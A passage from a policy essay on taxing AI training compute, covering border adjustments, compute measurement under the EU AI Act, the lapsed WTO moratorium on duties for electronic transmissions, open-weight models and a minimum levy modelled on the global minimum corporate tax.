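Suppose a developer uses $2 billion of computing in Canada to train a model that earns 40% of its revenue in the United States. A 10% American levy on 40% of that computing comes to $80 million. If Canada has already collected a 4% levy on all of it, also $80 million, the developer gets credit for 40% of the Canadian levy and owes the United States $48 million.

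A developer that trained the same model in the United States would pay the full $200 million. Moving to a country without a levy would still save it $120 million, because the border charge covers only American sales. To remove the incentive to move, the United States would have to refund the levy on foreign sales. Without a refund, the border charge would weaken that incentive by 40%, so a developer that would otherwise leave at a levy of 10% would stay until the levy reached about 17%.

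The calculation is also easier for steel than for AI. Each extra tonne of steel causes more emissions, whereas a developer trains a model once and can then serve any number of customers with it. Officials would have to spread the training compute over the model's sales before anyone knew how long customers would use it. They could charge a provisional amount each year and correct it later, but developers replace many models within a year or so.

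#### Measuring the computing

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, already makes developers of general-purpose models record how much computing they used in training. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The total for a large run is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, do about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations.

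Under the European Commission's guidance, developers should estimate their training compute to within about 30% of the true figure. That is accurate enough to apply a threshold but not to calculate a tax. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is far above the threshold even with a 30% error, but the same error on a levy of $200 million is $60 million, and the developer would have good reason to underestimate.

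Deciding which computing to count is also hard. The Act's preamble includes the computing used to prepare synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model, as well as the main training run. Developers also run many experiments that lead to no product. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to such experiments rather than the final training of released models. A charge on final runs alone would miss most of that computing, while a charge that included experiments would need a rule for dividing them among later models.

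A developer could also train a very large model abroad, use its answers to train a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one at home. The smaller model would have a low compute figure, even though much of its ability came from the larger one. Scrap metal creates a similar problem for the carbon charge. Officials could add part of the larger model's compute to the smaller one's, but only if they knew the larger model existed.

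#### Checking it in another country

For foreign steel, the EU relies on independent verifiers and default values. Both methods could work for AI, and verification might be easier in some cases. A developer that rents compute has invoices from the cloud provider, and an American developer that trains in Abu Dhabi keeps its accounts in the United States, where the tax authority can demand them.

A levy would be hardest to enforce on a Chinese developer with its own data centers. Its government would probably not admit American or European auditors, and it could refuse to let the company hand over records. The default value for a steel plant is based on its country's average, but AI models vary too much for an average to be useful. Officials might instead estimate compute from a model's size, speed and test scores, and add a large mark-up. Better training methods can produce the same scores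 with much less computing, so these estimates could be wrong by a large factor. The American export rules would not help much, because their limits apply to the capacity of the chips in a data center, not to how much of it was used to train a model.

### Duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streaming, and they extended the promise every couple of years. It lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without an extension. Brazil blocked the text over the lack of progress on agriculture, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). The United States wanted five more years. India and other developing countries objected that the promise costs them revenue. Business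 Standard's *WTO talks conclude, no consensus on extension of ecommerce duty moratorium* puts the loss at about $10 billion a year for developing countries as a whole.

The WTO's General Council later met without reaching a decision, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described the promise as "currently lapsed". The lapse does not impose duties automatically, because each country decides whether to charge them. In Yaoundé, 66 members went ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce that keeps the ban among them. The United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have questioned that agreement's status within the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Some trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Canada and Mexico, contain their own bans.

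The lapse therefore removes one obstacle to a customs duty on AI services, but a government may not need one. The promise never stopped countries from charging value-added tax on foreign streaming. A levy that domestic and foreign sellers both pay would probably count as an internal tax too. A charge on foreign training alone would be harder to defend, and a government would have to show that the charge only matched what domestic developers had paid.

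The carbon charge will be the first test of that argument, though for goods. On 25 September the WTO agreed to set up a panel to hear Russia's complaint against it, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026). India and 17 other members, including China and the United States, reserved the right to take part. The result won't settle the matter for services, because separate WTO rules require equal treatment for them only in the sectors each country has listed.

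### Models that are free to download

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on their own computers. The developer makes no sale, so a sales levy or a border charge based on sales would raise nothing from this use.

Cloud companies sell access to such models, and a government could charge them instead of the developer, much as the EU charges the importer of steel instead of the mill. But a cloud company in Virginia that offers a Chinese model doesn't know how much computing went into it. If ten companies offered the same model, each one's share of the charge would depend on the others' sales. A bank that ran the model on its own servers would pay nothing.

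Even if nobody could escape a levy by moving, companies that now pay for AI services could therefore switch to free models. They would switch less completely than Swedish bond dealers did, because a free model may be less capable and they would have to run it themselves. Few would switch to avoid a 3% levy, but many might to avoid a 50% levy.

A levy on the site or the chip works better in this case because it raises the cost of running a downloaded model as well as of training one at home, and a bank has to run the model somewhere. It would still miss training done abroad.

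### What the EU AI Act shows

The EU's AI Act is the best existing example of an AI rule that depends on where a model is offered. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even for free, wherever the company is established. The preamble adds that developers must respect European copyright rules regardless of where they trained the model. Moving a training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi therefore does not change a developer's obligations to the EU.

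Large American developers have mostly accepted this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act in 2025. Meta refused to sign but kept offering its AI assistant in Europe. However, the licenses for its Llama models that handle images bar companies based in the EU from using them. When a rule applies to whatever is sold in a market, companies escape it by withdrawing products from that market.

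The Act is only weak evidence about a levy. Writing documentation costs a frontier developer very little compared with a levy of 10% of its training bill, so companies that accept the paperwork might not accept the levy. The Act did not let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nobody yet knows how the Commission would collect from a foreign developer with no office, staff or paying customers in Europe.

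### A minimum levy among a few countries

Countries would not need to charge for computing at the border if every country that hosts it charged a similar levy. Few countries do, and the United States and China together have most AI compute. But the fewer countries stayed outside the agreement, the more each would gain from staying out, because they could offer developers the only untaxed sites.

The global minimum corporate tax was designed for this problem. In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. If a country charges less, the company's home country can collect the difference. If the home country doesn't, the other countries where the company operates can.

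Suppose the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) both join a minimum levy of 3% on compute, and an American company runs a site in Abu Dhabi with $10 billion of yearly receipts. If the UAE charges nothing, the United States collects $300 million from the company. If the UAE charges 3%, the company pays the same amount but the UAE keeps the money, so the UAE gains nothing by staying at zero. The minimum tax on profits has led low-tax countries to tax large multinationals more. In 2025, Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% for these companies, and the UAE raised its rate for them from 9% to 15%.

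The United States never adopted the agreed rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies, but dropped the proposal after the other G7 countries promised to exempt those companies. The wider group of governments agreed to the exemption in January 2026. Other countries can no longer top up the tax of companies with an American parent, though the host country can still charge its own minimum. The United States had argued for the exemption on the grounds that it has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, though at a somewhat lower rate.

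A similar exemption would weaken a levy on compute more than it might weaken one in other industries, because American companies own most of the taxed equipment. A minimum levy that exempted them would cover little. If the United States led the agreement, it could collect from its own companies abroad without other countries' consent, and other host countries would have a reason to charge the levy themselves. The precedent shows that a minimum tax can change the behavior of low-tax countries, but also that the country with the most large companies can insist on its own terms.

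The minimum tax also treats data centers lightly. A company can exclude profit equal to 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment in the country. The 1-gigawatt site in the last section makes a profit of $2.5 billion a year, and its buildings and servers are worth an average of about $35 billion in the first year, so the exclusion covers about $1.7 billion of the profit. If the host country charged no tax, the company would owe about $114 million, compared with $375 million without the exclusion. The rate is higher until 2033, and at the 2026 rate of 7.4% the exclusion would cover the whole profit. Governments included it because they wanted to stop companies from moving profits on paper, not to stop countries from competing for factories. An agreement on compute would have to charge for the equipment that the minimum tax leaves out.

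The countries concerned already cooperate on AI security, but not on a levy. The UAE joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in January and was among nine American partners that pledged in November to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that month that the two had agreed to work on "joint guard rails", but gave no details. If the aim is only to stop developers from moving abroad, China's participation matters less than its share of compute suggests, because American developers could hardly move their training there under the export rules. It matters much more if the aim is to slow AI everywhere, since Chinese developers could continue untaxed.
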